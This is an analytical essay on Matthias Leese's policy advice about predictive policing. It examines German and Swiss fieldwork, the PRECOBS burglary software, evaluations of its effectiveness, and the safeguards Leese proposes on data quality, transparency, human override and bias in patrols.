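# Matthias Leese's policy advice on predictive policing

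## The policy texts and the police software behind them

Predictive policing is the use of software to estimate where and when crime is likely to happen, or who is likely to commit it, so that the police can act beforehand. Matthias Leese, a political scientist who studied how German and Swiss police forces took up such software, has written several advisory texts that conditionally support its use. In *Predictive Policing: Proceed, but with Care*, a four-page brief, Leese (2020) told policymakers and police chiefs that data-driven tools can make police work more effective and efficient, but can also undermine civil liberties and damage relations between the police and the public. He therefore advised police forces to use the tools only under seven conditions, which concern the data, the software, the people who operate it and the patrols that act on the results.

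Leese took his doctorate in international relations at the University of Tübingen. In 2016 he joined ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, as a senior researcher at its Center for Security Studies, which specialises in Swiss and international security policy. He later became ETH's assistant professor for technology and governance, according to his University of Zurich profile page, *Matthias Leese*. In autumn 2026 he was teaching at the University of Zurich.

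The earliest policy text is a chapter on predictive policing in Switzerland, which Leese wrote for the 2018 edition of the Center's annual bulletin on Swiss security policy. ETH Zurich's catalogue of his publications, *Matthias Leese*, lists it beside chapters on cyber security and peace policy and an interview with the chief of the Swiss armed forces, so its readers were presumably people with a general interest in the country's security. The December 2020 brief had a narrower audience, the people who decide whether a police force buys predictive policing software and how it uses it.

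In November 2022 CEPOL, the EU's police training agency, published much of the same advice for European law enforcement readers. *Digital Data and Algorithms in Law Enforcement* (Leese, 2022) extended the subject beyond crime forecasts to biometric identification, automated surveillance and the linking of large databases, although its evidence still came from the German and Swiss research on predictive policing. The 2026 working paper, *Towards systematic data governance in law enforcement*, advises police organisations on maintaining their data, for which Leese proposes a dedicated unit. It draws on new evidence from a large survey and a case study of European law enforcement and border control. Both came from CURATE, a data quality project for which Leese won a European Research Council grant in 2021, according to the University of Zurich.

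### The fieldwork

The seven conditions in the 2020 brief come from the final chapter of *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021), a book based on about three years of field research in Germany and Switzerland. Leese and Simon Egbert, who trained in sociology and criminology, had separately started almost identical projects. They met at a workshop in Freiburg in March 2017, discovered that they had begun to interview some of the same people, and decided to work together.

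Between 2016 and 2019, the researchers studied 11 police departments, seven German state forces and four Swiss forces. Each was using prediction software, testing it or developing its own. The researchers held 62 interviews, most with police officers, including crime analysts, shift supervisors and patrol officers, and some with the software's designers and programmers. They watched analysts at work and sat in on a 2018 meeting where police from Germany, Switzerland and Austria compared their experiences with one program and gave feedback to its manufacturer. They recorded these observations in 40 field protocols. They used a further 378 documents, including manuals, screenshots, evaluations and parliamentary debates, to check what people had told them. They then coded all this material by theme, starting with categories such as "data" and "space" and adding others as they read.

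This is good evidence about the inside of a police force, such as which shortcuts officers take, what analysts distrust, and how a forecast gets from one office to the next. It is weaker evidence about the public. Leese writes that the study paid particular attention to civil liberties and to relations between police and population, but Egbert and Leese's account of their method mentions no interviews with residents of the areas under extra patrol and no time spent on patrol. The advice on street encounters must therefore rely on officers' own accounts and other scholars' work. Egbert and Leese caution that their findings may not generalise easily, because police organisation varies so much from place to place, though they also found a close match with earlier research on policing and digital technology.

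### Predicting people and predicting places

The term "predictive policing" came into use in the United States in 2008. It gained wide attention from 2011, when the police in Santa Cruz and Los Angeles introduced a program called PredPol. Money was short after the financial crisis, and police chiefs hoped to get more out of the officers they had. In Europe, the Zurich municipal police and the Bavarian state police were among the first to experiment with predictive policing. By then the term covered two rather different activities.

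Person-based prediction estimates the risk that a particular individual will commit, or be the victim of, a crime. Some systems compare a person's characteristics with those of known offenders and treat a close match as a sign of risk. Others look at the person's contacts, on the theory that arrests among friends and relatives help predict the person's own risk. The Chicago police used the second method in 2013 for the Strategic Subject List, better known as the "heat list", which was meant to identify the people most likely to shoot someone or be shot. Officers then told those people that the police were watching them. Egbert and Leese draw on existing literature to discuss such systems, while their own fieldwork dealt with predictions about places.

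Place-based prediction estimates crime risk for an area and a period, without naming any person. The simplest method predicts more crime where crime has been frequent. A more elaborate method, risk terrain modelling, uses features of the surroundings, such as income levels, metro stations, nightlife or the weather, and can in principle mark an area as risky without any recent crime there. Most of the software in the German and Swiss study used a third method, based on the near-repeat pattern.

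The near-repeat pattern is the tendency of one burglary to be followed soon by others nearby. The usual explanation treats the burglar as a professional who weighs effort against risk. Someone who has scouted a neighbourhood, found homes worth entering and burgled one without being caught can use the same knowledge again with little extra effort. But staying too long is dangerous because the police will react, so the burglar strikes several times in quick succession and moves on. Criminologists have confirmed the pattern most extensively for domestic burglary. PredPol's designers expressed a similar idea mathematically with a model borrowed from earthquake research, in which each crime raises the expected rate of further crimes nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks.

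Not every burglary begins a series. A program that sent patrols out after each one would waste much police time, so the practical problem is to distinguish the first burglary in a professional's series from an isolated one.

### From burglary report to patrol

Egbert and Leese describe a Monday morning in a Swiss police station in the summer of 2016. An officer imports data on the weekend's residential burglaries across the city into a laptop and runs PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System), commercial software from the German company IfmPt. It shows him the areas with a raised risk of further burglaries in the next 72 hours. He then checks the data behind each alert. He dismisses one alert because the burglary does not look professional to him; it seems to involve trouble in a relationship and is probably a one-off. He confirms the others and writes a short memo on each, with a colour-coded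 risk map and recommended measures. The memos go to central planning and from there to local stations. Patrols will then pay extra attention to these areas and perhaps stop cars or check people. They are mainly meant to deter burglars by being visible, so they may never see one.

The officer's work that morning depends on several earlier steps, starting with the victim's report, which the police don't control. Officers seldom discover burglaries themselves. Victims usually report them, because the insurance company will want a police report. But a family returning from holiday may not know which night the burglary happened, and some victims wait days to call. One interviewee complained that PRECOBS would still issue an alert for a five-day-old burglary because the report was new.

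A patrol officer then records the burglary at the scene: the address, the approximate time, the means of entry and the missing items. Most of this has to fit a fixed list of codes. One analyst said that about 50 codes related to residential burglary and that finding the right one was an art. Officers at the end of a night shift do not always try to find it, and often enter levering, the most common means of entry, because they know that code by heart.

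Police forces also had to choose which records to analyse. They typically kept an administrative database, which was updated quickly from the first call onwards but was unreliable, and a separate investigations database, which was more accurate but much slower. The departments in the study chose the administrative database despite knowing its faults, because a burglary series could be over by the time the better data arrived.

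PRECOBS itself does something fairly simple with these data. Before a force begins to use it, a simulation goes through the force's past burglaries and finds the areas where near repeats have been common. When a new burglary occurs in one of those areas, the software compares it with two sets of criteria:

- Trigger criteria suggest a professional. Examples are a quietly drilled window, or the theft of jewellery, which is easy to carry and to sell.
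- Anti-trigger criteria suggest a spontaneous or amateur act, such as a smashed window, which makes noise, or the theft of a television, which is hard to take away.

PRECOBS uses only a few inputs, usually the time of a burglary, the means of entry, the haul, the type of housing and the location. It doesn't use suspect profiles. If the combination points to a professional, the software issues an alert for that neighbourhood and a limited period. The alert is an estimate of raised burglary risk, not evidence that a burglary will happen. PRECOBS predicts only repeats of burglaries already on record.

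At this point the process stops until a person steps in. All the departments in the study had set up their software this way, although one interviewee said full automation would have been no technical problem. The main reason was distrust of the data. An operator can fill in a missing detail, or notice a sign of a private quarrel that the codes do not show, as the Swiss officer did in 2016.

The alerts that pass this check still have to reach patrols at a useful time of day. They usually run for five to seven days, but patrols do not cover the area around the clock. One force labelled its alerts by the time of day at which the burglar seemed to work. In winter that is often the three or four hours or so between dusk and the residents' return from work, which leaves the police about 20 hours to correct the data, run the analysis and brief the next shift. One round a day is enough, and the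 authors found little, if any, "real-time" flow of data. Anything that happens during the patrols, including a new burglary, is included in the next round.

### What the advice was built on

Egbert and Leese found little "Big Data" or artificial intelligence in everyday use, although police managers, politicians and the press had often presented predictive policing as a technological revolution. Most of the tools combined established criminological theories with rather simple models and a few facts about each crime. Six of the 11 departments used PRECOBS at some point during the study, and others took it as a reference point when they developed their own programs. Egbert and Leese thought its main contribution was arguably to automate an analysis that people had previously done by hand. One developer said that any capable police officer could do the same work, but that a machine does not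 get tired. Automation also made the analysis faster, whereas manual forecasts had tended to be out of date by the time they were ready.

Leese therefore based his advice on place-based burglary forecasts from simple software, with a person checking each alert. This is a narrow base for the claim, at the end of the 2020 brief, that the recommendations will apply equally to future versions of predictive policing and to other analytical tools. Some of the worries do seem to carry over, since careless crime reports would also distort the results of a more powerful program, perhaps less visibly. It is harder to say the same of human control. An operator who doubts a PRECOBS alert can look up the burglary that triggered it and judge whether a professional committed it. A system that finds its own patterns in very large datasets may offer nothing so easy to check, and the fieldwork could not show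 how police officers would cope with one.

Even the simple tools did not all stay in use. The police of Basel-Landschaft, one of the four Swiss forces in the study, stopped using PRECOBS in 2020, the year of the brief. According to AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that tracks the use of automated systems, the software no longer met the canton's increased requirements for crime analysis.

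## Does predictive policing reduce crime?

The 2020 brief begins with the claim that data-driven analysis "can increase the effectiveness and efficiency of police work". Leese made a slightly weaker claim in the text, that the police could arguably get better results with fewer resources. He cited no evaluation for this and gave no number of burglaries prevented. He relied on interviews and observation, which can show how officers use a tool but not how many burglaries there would have been without it. Estimating that requires comparing places or periods that had the software with similar ones that did not.

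The book on which the brief is based gives a fuller and much more doubtful answer. In a chapter called "Does it work, though?", Egbert and Leese wrote that there is "no definite answer". Few researchers had tried to measure the effect systematically, and their results contradicted each other. The brief omits all of this, although its readers were the people deciding whether to buy the software. The last of its seven conditions tells police forces to assess the software's capacities and limits carefully, but Leese explains this condition by discussing the root causes of crime, not whether the forecasts prevent crime.

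### Why the effect is hard to measure

If patrols pass through an area for a week after an alert and no burglary happens, they may have deterred the burglar. But as one officer suggested to Egbert and Leese, the burglar may have fallen ill or would have moved on anyway, in which case the patrols achieved nothing. Nobody can tell which explanation is right, because nobody can observe the same week without the patrols.

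The hit rate, the share of alerts that are followed by a burglary, doesn't show whether the police prevented any burglaries. Suppose two programs, A and B, each issue alerts for 100 areas in a winter. Without extra patrols, 30 of A's areas would see another burglary, but the patrols prevent 10 of these, so A's hit rate is 20%. B is worse at predicting. Only 20 of its areas would see another burglary, and the patrols prevent none of them, so its hit rate is also 20%. If A's patrols had prevented 20 burglaries, its hit rate would have dropped to 10%, and A would have looked worse at predicting than B.

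Police could tell the two apart by leaving a random selection of alerts unanswered. Burglaries would then follow about 30% of A's unanswered alerts but only 20% of its answered ones. For B, the percentage would be the same whether or not police answered the alerts.

A senior officer told Egbert and Leese about something like an unplanned test of PRECOBS in one city. In the autumn of 2015, the units that usually followed up its alerts had to help with the arrival of refugees. The officer said that the program kept issuing alerts, all the predicted burglaries occurred, and burglary in the city rose significantly. Egbert and Leese rightly called this anecdotal at best, since the weeks were not chosen at random and much else about that autumn was unusual.

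City-wide burglary totals are no better than hit rates for judging whether predictive policing works, because burglary was falling almost everywhere. Gerstner and Dohse (2023) report in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* that recorded residential burglaries in Germany fell by about 30%, from 167,136 in 2015 to 116,540 in 2017. The figures fell in all 16 states and in much of the rest of Europe, for reasons that remain unclear, so a police force that bought software at the peak could expect a large decline even if the software had no effect.

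Burglars may also move to other areas. Egbert and Leese found no sudden rise in burglary in neighbouring areas without the software, and their interviewees thought that professional burglars put too much work into scouting a neighbourhood to switch quickly. This is somewhat reassuring, but a few displaced burglaries would be easy to miss while total burglaries were falling so fast.

Other measures that police take at the same time also make the effect of predictive policing hard to measure. Some forces sent officers door to door with advice on better locks while the alerts were running. If a burglary then failed, the cause might have been the lock or the patrol. A disappointing result is just as hard to interpret, because the cause could be the crime data, the model, the operator's judgement, the message to the local station or a patrol that was too busy to go.

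Egbert and Leese thought a proper experiment would be extremely difficult to run. They also objected on ethical grounds, arguing that the police should not deliberately give some neighbourhoods less protection than others. This objection assumes that the extra patrols protect people, which is what the experiment would test. By the time their book came out, one German state had run such an experiment, but the results were not yet public.

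### The PRECOBS trials in Baden-Württemberg

The police of Baden-Württemberg, in south-west Germany, tested PRECOBS twice in and around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe. Researchers at a Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated both trials.

The first ran from the end of October 2015 to the end of April 2016 and produced 183 alerts. After each alert, the police were to give extra attention to the area within 500 metres of the burglary for seven days. Gerstner, in *Using Predictive Policing to Prevent Residential Burglary*, used anonymised GPS data from police cars to check whether they did. The check was valuable because German and Swiss forces may not track their own patrol cars and usually have little idea whether anyone has followed an alert. Police presence rose after about 94% of the alerts, by 73% on average. The alerts reached the local station fairly quickly, about 30 hours after the burglary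 on average, while half of the follow-up burglaries took place more than 50 hours after it.

The most encouraging sign was that the near-repeat pattern weakened in the parts of Stuttgart that PRECOBS had marked as prone to it. In the winter before the trial, the chance of another burglary within 500 metres and a week was 85% higher in those areas than it would have been without any such pattern. During the trial it was only 23% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, while the pattern persisted in the city as a whole. Karlsruhe's figures moved the same way. Gerstner took this as an indication of a moderate effect but did not claim that the software had caused the change. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, since areas picked for having many near repeats tend to have fewer the next year.

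There was little to evaluate outside the cities. In the rural district of Calw, only three of 69 burglaries occurred in areas where PRECOBS could issue an alert.

The second trial, from August 2017 to June 2018, included the experiment. According to Gerstner and Dohse, it was the first truly experimental evaluation of a police measure in Germany. During the winter months, operators used PRECOBS as before and decided which alerts to accept. They entered each accepted alert into a web application, which determined at random whether they should forward it. Forwarded alerts led to the usual extra patrols. When an alert was withheld, or "silent", local officers did what they normally would after a burglary. Gerstner and Dohse thought withholding alerts was ethically acceptable because nobody had shown that the alerts prevented burglaries, and because responding to them tied up officers who might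 have been more useful elsewhere. Operators could still send extra patrols if burglaries clustered unusually, and did so five times.

The experiment covered 171 alerts. The table shows how many of them a further burglary followed, within 500 metres and seven days.

| Type of alert | Forwarded to patrols | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic: burglary inside a near-repeat area | 4 of 22 (18%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
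| Operator's own: burglary close to such an area | 17 of 63 (27%) | 9 of 56 (16%) |
| Free: unconnected with any such area | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| All | 24 of 95 (25%) | 16 of 76 (21%) |

In this simple comparison, the forwarded alerts did no better than the silent ones. If one counts burglaries instead of alerts, there were 34 after the 95 forwarded alerts (0.36 per alert) and 30 after the 76 silent ones (0.39 per alert). None of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

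The study's summary nevertheless gives a more favourable figure of 0.29 fewer follow-up burglaries for each forwarded alert. This comes from a statistical model that also controls for the increase in patrol time, the type of alert, and the distance to the nearest near-repeat area and to the nearest junction with a major road. The effect became significant only when Gerstner and Dohse added the distance to the junction, and they found it hard to explain why that should matter so much. They had also tried various models, some more robust than others, and with so few alerts one of them could easily produce a significant result by luck. Controlling for patrol time is also a problem, because alerts are supposed to work by increasing patrols. Once the model holds patrol time constant, it is unclear what the remaining effect measures.

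Even at face value, achieving the effect takes a lot of police time. In Stuttgart, each alert took up about 79 hours of police work. If an alert prevents 0.29 burglaries, that comes to roughly 270 hours per burglary prevented. Some of those burglaries may only have moved beyond the 500 metres, which the study could not measure. The figure is crude, because the police would have spent some of those hours in the area anyway.

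The experiment might also have missed a real effect, partly because police patrolled more even after silent alerts. In Stuttgart, patrol time rose by about 85% after silent alerts and 180% after forwarded ones. In the Karlsruhe police area, the figures were 23% and 31%, which is hardly a difference. The sample was also very small. By the usual formula for trial size, each group would need about 450 alerts to give a good chance of detecting a drop of a third, from 21% to 14%. That is more than five times what two police areas supplied in a whole winter.

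The automatic alerts are the most promising part of the result and best reflect the theory behind the software. Burglaries followed fewer of them when patrols responded, but there were only 40, less than a quarter of the total. Operators had created most of the others by their own judgement, and burglaries followed more of those when patrols responded. With the manufacturer's wider definition of a follow-up burglary, this adverse result became statistically significant. Gerstner and Dohse suggested that operators often issue such alerts when burglaries are already increasing, perhaps because of offenders who are hard to deter. This could explain why patrols made no difference, but not why they would make things worse, since alerts of this kind were divided at random between the two groups. The adverse result was probably due to chance, but it gives no support to the idea that officers' judgement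 improved on the program's.

Baden-Württemberg stopped using PRECOBS in 2019, after both rounds of evaluation. According to Egbert and Leese, critics complained that burglary had fallen too far for anyone to judge the forecasts, and that arrests had not increased in the areas under alert. The second complaint is a little unfair, because the program was meant to deter burglars. The cantonal police of Zurich dropped PRECOBS the same year because it was hard to connect to their computer systems, needed a fairly large number of past cases and covered only burglary. The city's municipal police kept it. Both forces that dropped PRECOBS said they had rejected the product, not predictive policing as such, and the canton of Zurich began to look into developing its own software.

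### SKALA and the changing meaning of success

North Rhine-Westphalia built its own system, SKALA, which calculates burglary risk for residential districts from crime records and social data. The state's criminal police office evaluated it with an independent research institute from Bremen. The evaluation covered May 2015 to January 2018 and eventually included six police authorities, among them Cologne and Düsseldorf.

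LKA NRW's *Kooperative Evaluation des Projekts „SKALA“* (2018) found no measurable effect on burglary so far. The evaluators thought that a longer period might reveal one, since some of the authorities had joined only about 11 months before the end. They also found that many of the officers who were supposed to patrol the forecast areas knew little about SKALA, so the lack of a measurable effect may be due as much to the patrols as to the forecasts. A comparison with control areas did not help because, as Gerstner and Dohse noted, the numbers were too small.

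The evaluators still recommended extending SKALA to other police authorities, citing other benefits that police staff had described in interviews and group discussions: a fuller picture of local crime, closer cooperation between departments, a clearer idea of where to deploy officers, and friendly reactions from residents who saw more police. These may well be real improvements, but departments can cooperate without a forecast, and residents would presumably have welcomed the extra patrols whatever the reason for them.

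Egbert and Leese saw this as part of a wider habit. Only one of the evaluators' six criteria for SKALA concerned burglary numbers and solved cases. Others concerned whether the software produced its risk estimates and whether the police had fitted them into their daily routine. In Lower Saxony, evaluators likewise could not prove that the PreMAP software had reduced crime, but praised it for improving communication and speeding up the supply of mobile devices to patrols. Elsewhere, police simply pointed to falling crime figures. One senior officer recalled that burglary had dropped by 30% after a trial and said, "What exactly caused it did not even matter."

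Burglary had become a political issue. In one German state it had risen by 80% between 2007 and 2012, and an election was coming up. Ministers promised results from the new software, and police chiefs who had been told to start the following week could not set up a careful trial. When the first test phases ended, every department in Egbert and Leese's study decided to continue with predictive policing in principle, though some changed the product. Alexander Gluba, who has written on the Lower Saxony project, argued that the method rests largely on a belief that it will work.

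In a research project that reported its results in 2019, the Hamburg police examined whether predictive policing could have a place in police work. They did not test a particular program, so the project provides no evidence on whether predictive policing reduces burglaries.

### Trials in the United States and Britain

The best-known favourable result comes from a trial that George Mohler and colleagues published in 2015, with the police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. According to Gerstner and Dohse, a computer and a crime analyst each predicted which small squares on the map would see crime, and patrols received one of the two predictions at random. The officers could not tell which one they had. Crime fell when patrols followed the computer's predictions, compared with when they did not.

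This design is cleverer than most, but it tests whether an algorithm chose better places than a human analyst did, which is slightly different from testing whether predictive policing reduces crime. The comparison matters for a force that already directs its patrols by analysis. But several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, as R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* points out. The inspector general of the Los Angeles police later concluded that there was too little data to show that PredPol had reduced crime, and the department dropped it in 2020.

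In Shreveport, Louisiana, the research organisation RAND compared districts that used a statistical model built by the local police with similar districts that did not. It found no meaningful drop in property crime. The trial included only a few districts and could have missed a modest effect, so it is stronger evidence against claims of a large reduction in crime than against claims of a small one.

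### Faster analysis and its price

Leese's argument for the other half of his claim, efficiency, was more specific. He wrote that automation lets the police analyse crime much faster, on a larger scale and without random error. The people who used PRECOBS in Baden-Württemberg agreed about the speed. In interviews with Gerstner and Dohse, those in Stuttgart said the program did in minutes what would otherwise take hours, and called its analytical functions the greatest gain. They especially liked seeing at what time of day burglaries were most frequent. Nobody measured the time saved, and there were only four interviews, two with operators and two with senior detectives. Still, the claim is plausible and would hold even if the forecasts prevented no crime.

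It is unclear whether the software makes the police as a whole more efficient. The senior detectives could not say how it saved resources, and both mentioned its cost. They also warned against using it as an argument for cutting staff, which was called a "mortal sin" in one of the interviews. The minutes it saves an analyst are few compared with the dozens of patrol hours spent on each alert.

In the first trial, Gerstner surveyed more than 700 police officers and found them evenly split on whether predictive policing was promising. Among the highest level of managers, 65% wanted to continue with the software, compared with 46% in the group made up mainly of patrol officers. Those who handled the most alerts were the least keen, and some reported extra work or other tasks left undone. Part of this scepticism may be impatience with prevention in general, because officers can't see the crimes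 they deter.

Another advantage, according to operators, was that patrols were more willing to follow an instruction when it came with a PRECOBS alert. The word "alarm" motivated them more than being told that a lot was going on somewhere. This may be useful to a busy analyst, but it fits poorly with Leese's wish that officers treat a risk estimate as only a possibility.

Leese's claim that predictive policing "can help" is fair as a statement of what is possible. Near-repeat alerts may prevent a few burglaries in cities that have many, and analysts probably do save time. But a police chief would more likely read the claim as a reason to buy the software, and the evidence is too weak to justify that. Leese could not have cited the results of the randomised trial in 2020, though he knew the first evaluation and had co-written a chapter on the doubts. A sentence or two from that chapter would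 have helped his readers, ideally with the advice to forward only a random half of the alerts at first and to pool the results with other forces until there are enough to draw conclusions.

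## The safeguards Leese asks for

The benefits of predictive policing are so uncertain that it matters a lot whether the seven conditions in the 2020 brief would prevent harm. The conditions roughly follow the steps in making and using a forecast, from the crime report through the software and its operator to the patrol. Police forces would mostly have to hold themselves to these conditions.

### Gaps in crime data

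Leese first asks police to treat data as a partial account of the world. He writes that officers at a crime scene look for things that fit the categories in their database and discard other observations. Early in an investigation, they may also know little about what the burglar took. The software then carries these gaps, along with any careless coding, into its risk estimates. Leese recommends regular updates, strict quality control and scepticism, especially towards data from outside sources.

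How much this matters depends on the crime. Most burglary victims call the police, whereas nobody involved in a drug deal is likely to report it. Police records of drug dealing therefore partly show where officers have looked. In *Criminal Futures*, Egbert and Leese warn that forecasts based on such records can become self-fulfilling.

Suppose that 100 drug deals a month take place in each of two districts, and that officers notice 10% of deals on normal patrols and 20% when they patrol twice as much. If they double their patrols in district A, they will record 20 deals there and 10 in district B. The software will rate A as twice as risky, so the police will keep the extra patrols there, and next month's figures will again be 20 and 10. The forecast will seem right, even though both districts have the same number of deals.

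Arrest records have a similar weakness. One officer may take a drunk driver to the station, which creates a record, while another may let the driver park and call a taxi. Police also check some ethnic minorities and poor neighbourhoods more than others. Egbert and Leese point out that deleting names and ethnicity from the data may not remove this bias, because ethnicity often correlates with place of residence.

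Burglary was therefore a fairly easy case. In 2019 the manufacturer of PRECOBS released a new version, PRECOBS Enterprise, also intended for other crimes, including shoplifting, pickpocketing and sexual offences. Many victims of these crimes never go to the police, so the first condition would be harder to meet.

Leese's 2026 working paper proposes a Data Stewardship Unit inside each police organisation to control the quality of the data. In 2020 he had not explained who should do this. According to the summary in ETH Zurich's catalogue, the survey and case study behind the paper found fragmented IT systems, inconsistent data entry and unclear responsibility for data quality. The unit could standardise how officers record and handle data, strengthen compliance with legal and ethical rules, and improve coordination between departments. It would require political will, money and some reform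 of IT systems.

In *Data quality in European law enforcement and border control cooperation*, Leese and Marugg (2023) reported on a survey of 65 national police and border organisations in the EU and the Schengen area. They found that the organisations were increasingly aware of data quality problems but dealt with them in very different ways. These differences matter because EU-wide databases combine the organisations' records, so a careless entry in one country can mislead an officer in another.

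Standardising police records may be harder than it sounds. In 2023 Leese spent a week in a Swiss cantonal police force, where a crime analyst told him, "We still think in the form of documents." Officers write each report about one case for a particular reader, such as a prosecutor, while analysts need the same facts in the same form from hundreds of cases. *Adding Government to Proof* (Leese, 2025) describes how the force had tried and failed to standardise its reports further. Its analysts did much of the conversion by hand and left the original reports unchanged. Leese also cites research on officers who get around rigid templates because the templates leave out details they consider necessary, and on others who file false reports to improve their performance figures. If a stewardship unit only added more compulsory fields, it could make the data more uniform but less accurate.

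Such a unit also cannot correct every kind of bias. It can fix a wrong address or follow up on a missing date, but it cannot add drug deals that nobody saw. The police would still make the decisions about data. In the United States, *Using Data Governance and Data Management in Law Enforcement* (Hollywood, Woods and colleagues, 2024) reported on an expert panel that discussed much the same problems. According to the National Institute of Justice, which commissioned the work, the panel's five themes included better protection of police data and more community participation in decisions about that data.

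### Software the police can explain

Leese's second condition is that crime analysis software must remain transparent and comprehensible, whether the police buy it or build it. Software can become a black box because its calculations are too complex to follow or because the manufacturer treats them as a trade secret. Leese warns that a police force that cannot reconstruct a forecast cannot explain to the public why it sent patrols to one neighbourhood and not another. He also warns that officers may ignore software they cannot understand if they feel it is overriding their experience, in which case the force has wasted its money.

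Leese does not say what a police force should do when a vendor refuses to explain its product. Several German and Swiss forces avoided the problem by developing their own software, and Egbert and Leese report that trade secrecy was a major reason. But owning the code does not guarantee that anyone understands it. North Rhine-Westphalia's system, SKALA, uses machine learning, which can be much harder to follow than the few fixed criteria of the original PRECOBS.

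In Italy, Carlo Gatti, then a doctoral researcher in law at the University of Turku in Finland, approached developers and police agencies to find out how two proprietary systems work. In *Predictive policing in action* (2025), he reports that several of them were unresponsive or disclosed little, although he could still describe some features of one tool. Police agencies argued for secrecy, on grounds that Gatti disputes. So even if vendors opened their products to the police, the public might learn nothing. Leese's condition does not clearly separate disclosure to the police from disclosure to the public, but accountability to the public needs both.

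Gatti also found that Italian buyers were sceptical and that the companies were still struggling to establish themselves. This should give the police some bargaining power, since a vendor with few customers needs each one, but the authorities do not seem to be using it. Italy's Department of Public Security has announced a new system called GIOVE, which it is developing with a private company that it has not named. Gatti (2025), in *Policing the Future*, points out that the European Crime Prevention Network recommends in-house development instead. He calls the wider trend "soft privatisation". A company's software influences operational decisions, and the company owns the source code and chooses the inputs, even though nobody has formally given it police powers.

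Secrecy can also make an evaluation less useful. Bryant, Azhar and colleagues assessed how accurate the forecasts were in a London trial and how the police used them. The companies had supplied their products for free, and everyone involved was subject to non-disclosure agreements. The published report therefore omits passages that might identify the products, so other police forces cannot use the results to decide which product to buy.

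Police can demand transparency, but they have to do so before they sign a contract. The contract could require the vendor to disclose the product's inputs and rules, and allow the police to publish any evaluation. Leese's condition would be much stronger if he had added that police should not buy a product without such terms.

### Human control and the right to override

Leese's third condition rules out full automation "in principle". The software must not withhold information from its user or go past a critical point without the user's approval. Otherwise nobody can step in when the data look wrong or the recommendation makes no sense. This condition limits one of the technology's main attractions. Sandhu and Fussey (2020) note in *The ‘uberization of policing’?* that the claimed benefits of predictive policing centre on automating police decisions.

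Leese leaves open which points are critical. The forces in his study required approval before an alert went out to patrols, which is a sensible minimum. The newer PRECOBS Enterprise shows why a more exact rule would help. Its early-warning function monitors chosen places, objects, people or events and automatically issues an alert when a figure passes a threshold. Analysts set the threshold by hand, but nobody has to act after that. An alert sent to an analyst may be no more than a useful reminder, but if it went straight to a patrol car, the only human decision would be the choice of threshold, made weeks earlier without knowledge of the case.

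A person who has to approve each alert may still approve them all, because people tend to follow technical systems uncritically. Researchers call this automation bias, and Leese attributes it to the belief that such systems are objective and free of error. His fourth condition is therefore that humans must always make the decisions, that police should encourage them to question the software, and that they should have a formal right to overrule it.

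Leese refers to research on automation bias without naming a study, and his own fieldwork does not show that operators trusted PRECOBS too much. Some dismissed its alerts, and he also warns that officers may reject software they don't understand. The same police force could have both problems, because an analyst who uses the program every day may come to rely on it too much, while a patrol officer who receives only a map may think it useless.

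A right to override is of little use to someone who cannot check the result, so it depends on the transparency that vendors are reluctant to give. In a later book chapter, *Algorithm* (2025), Leese writes that people usually have to take an algorithm's output at face value, because checking even a simple algorithm would require considerable time and resources. The original PRECOBS was an exception, since the operator could look up the burglary behind an alert.

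Whether operators dismiss alerts also depends on who gets the blame. An operator who dismisses an alert may have to explain it if a burglary follows. One who accepts an alert has little to fear, because if nothing happens, the patrols may have deterred the burglar. Approving every alert is therefore safer for an operator's career, even if they don't trust the software. Leese's demand that police "institutionally enshrine" the right to dismiss alerts could help if it meant protecting operators who give a reason for doing so.

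Operators' judgement also has faults. At a conference of the Dutch Police Academy, the researcher Wendy Schreurs warned that algorithms are fallible and may strengthen ideas that investigators already hold. An officer might accept the alerts that match a hunch and dismiss the rest. The Baden-Württemberg experiment did not suggest that operators' own alerts were better than the program's. A more convincing argument for having a person decide is that the person is then accountable for the decision.

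A police force could check whether its operators really make the decisions by recording how many alerts they dismiss and why, and by occasionally inserting a test alert based on an obvious data error. If nobody catches the test alerts, the operators' right to override the system has no effect in practice.

### Risk estimates on the street

Leese's fifth condition is that forecasts passed on to patrols must make clear that the predicted burglary may not happen even if the police do nothing. He observed a tendency to treat a risk estimate as a fact.

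An invented example shows how large the misunderstanding can be. Suppose that a neighbourhood has a 1% chance of a burglary in an ordinary week, and that a recent break-in raises this to 4%. That fourfold increase may justify a patrol, but if the police ignored 100 such alerts, they should expect no burglary after 96 of them. An officer who hears only that the risk has quadrupled will probably set out in a different frame of mind from one who also hears that there is a 96% chance of no burglary. The chance of a burglary was higher in the Baden-Württemberg experiment, but about four in five of the alerts that operators withheld from patrols were still not followed by another burglary.

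Leese also advises police to balance targeted patrols with random and untargeted ones. Although he does not mention it, random patrols would also provide some check on the feedback loop in the drug-dealing example, because they take officers to places the software has not marked.

In his sixth condition, Leese warns that a risk estimate can change how officers see people. Officers may regard someone as suspicious merely for being in an area under alert. Leese calls checks on this basis alone a severe violation of the rule that police need probable cause to intervene.

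A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that 5,000 people pass through the neighbourhood during the week of the alert, and that exactly one of them is a burglar if a burglary happens at all. If the chance of a burglary is 4%, a randomly chosen passer-by has a 1 in 125,000 chance of being the burglar, compared with 1 in 500,000 without the alert. The alert quadruples that chance but still gives officers practically no reason to stop anyone. Seeing someone try door handles would give them a reason, with or without the alert.

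Prejudice influences whom officers choose to check. Patrol officers told Egbert and Leese that in areas under alert they were more attentive, stayed longer, and made more checks on people who didn't seem to fit the neighbourhood. Interviewees admitted that, by default, they regarded people who looked Eastern European, or whose cars had Eastern European number plates, as potential burglars. Egbert and Leese found no empirical evidence that such offenders commit a disproportionate number of recorded burglaries. But if officers check these people more often, they will also catch more burglars among them, and the arrest figures will then appear to justify the practice. The interviews do not show how many extra checks the alerts caused, but officers have little reason to invent an admission like this.

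German police can declare "danger zones", where officers may search bags without reasonable suspicion. Egbert and Leese also worry that patrols could confuse these zones with areas under alert, where officers have no extra powers.

All this weakens the common assumption that place-based forecasts are harmless because they name nobody. Gatti (2025), in *Theoretical Roots, Rationalisations, and Legal Contradictions of Predictive Policing*, disputes on theoretical grounds that person-based prediction is much more invasive than place-based prediction. Leese's interviews suggest at least one way the two can become similar, since the software marks an area and the officer then picks the person.

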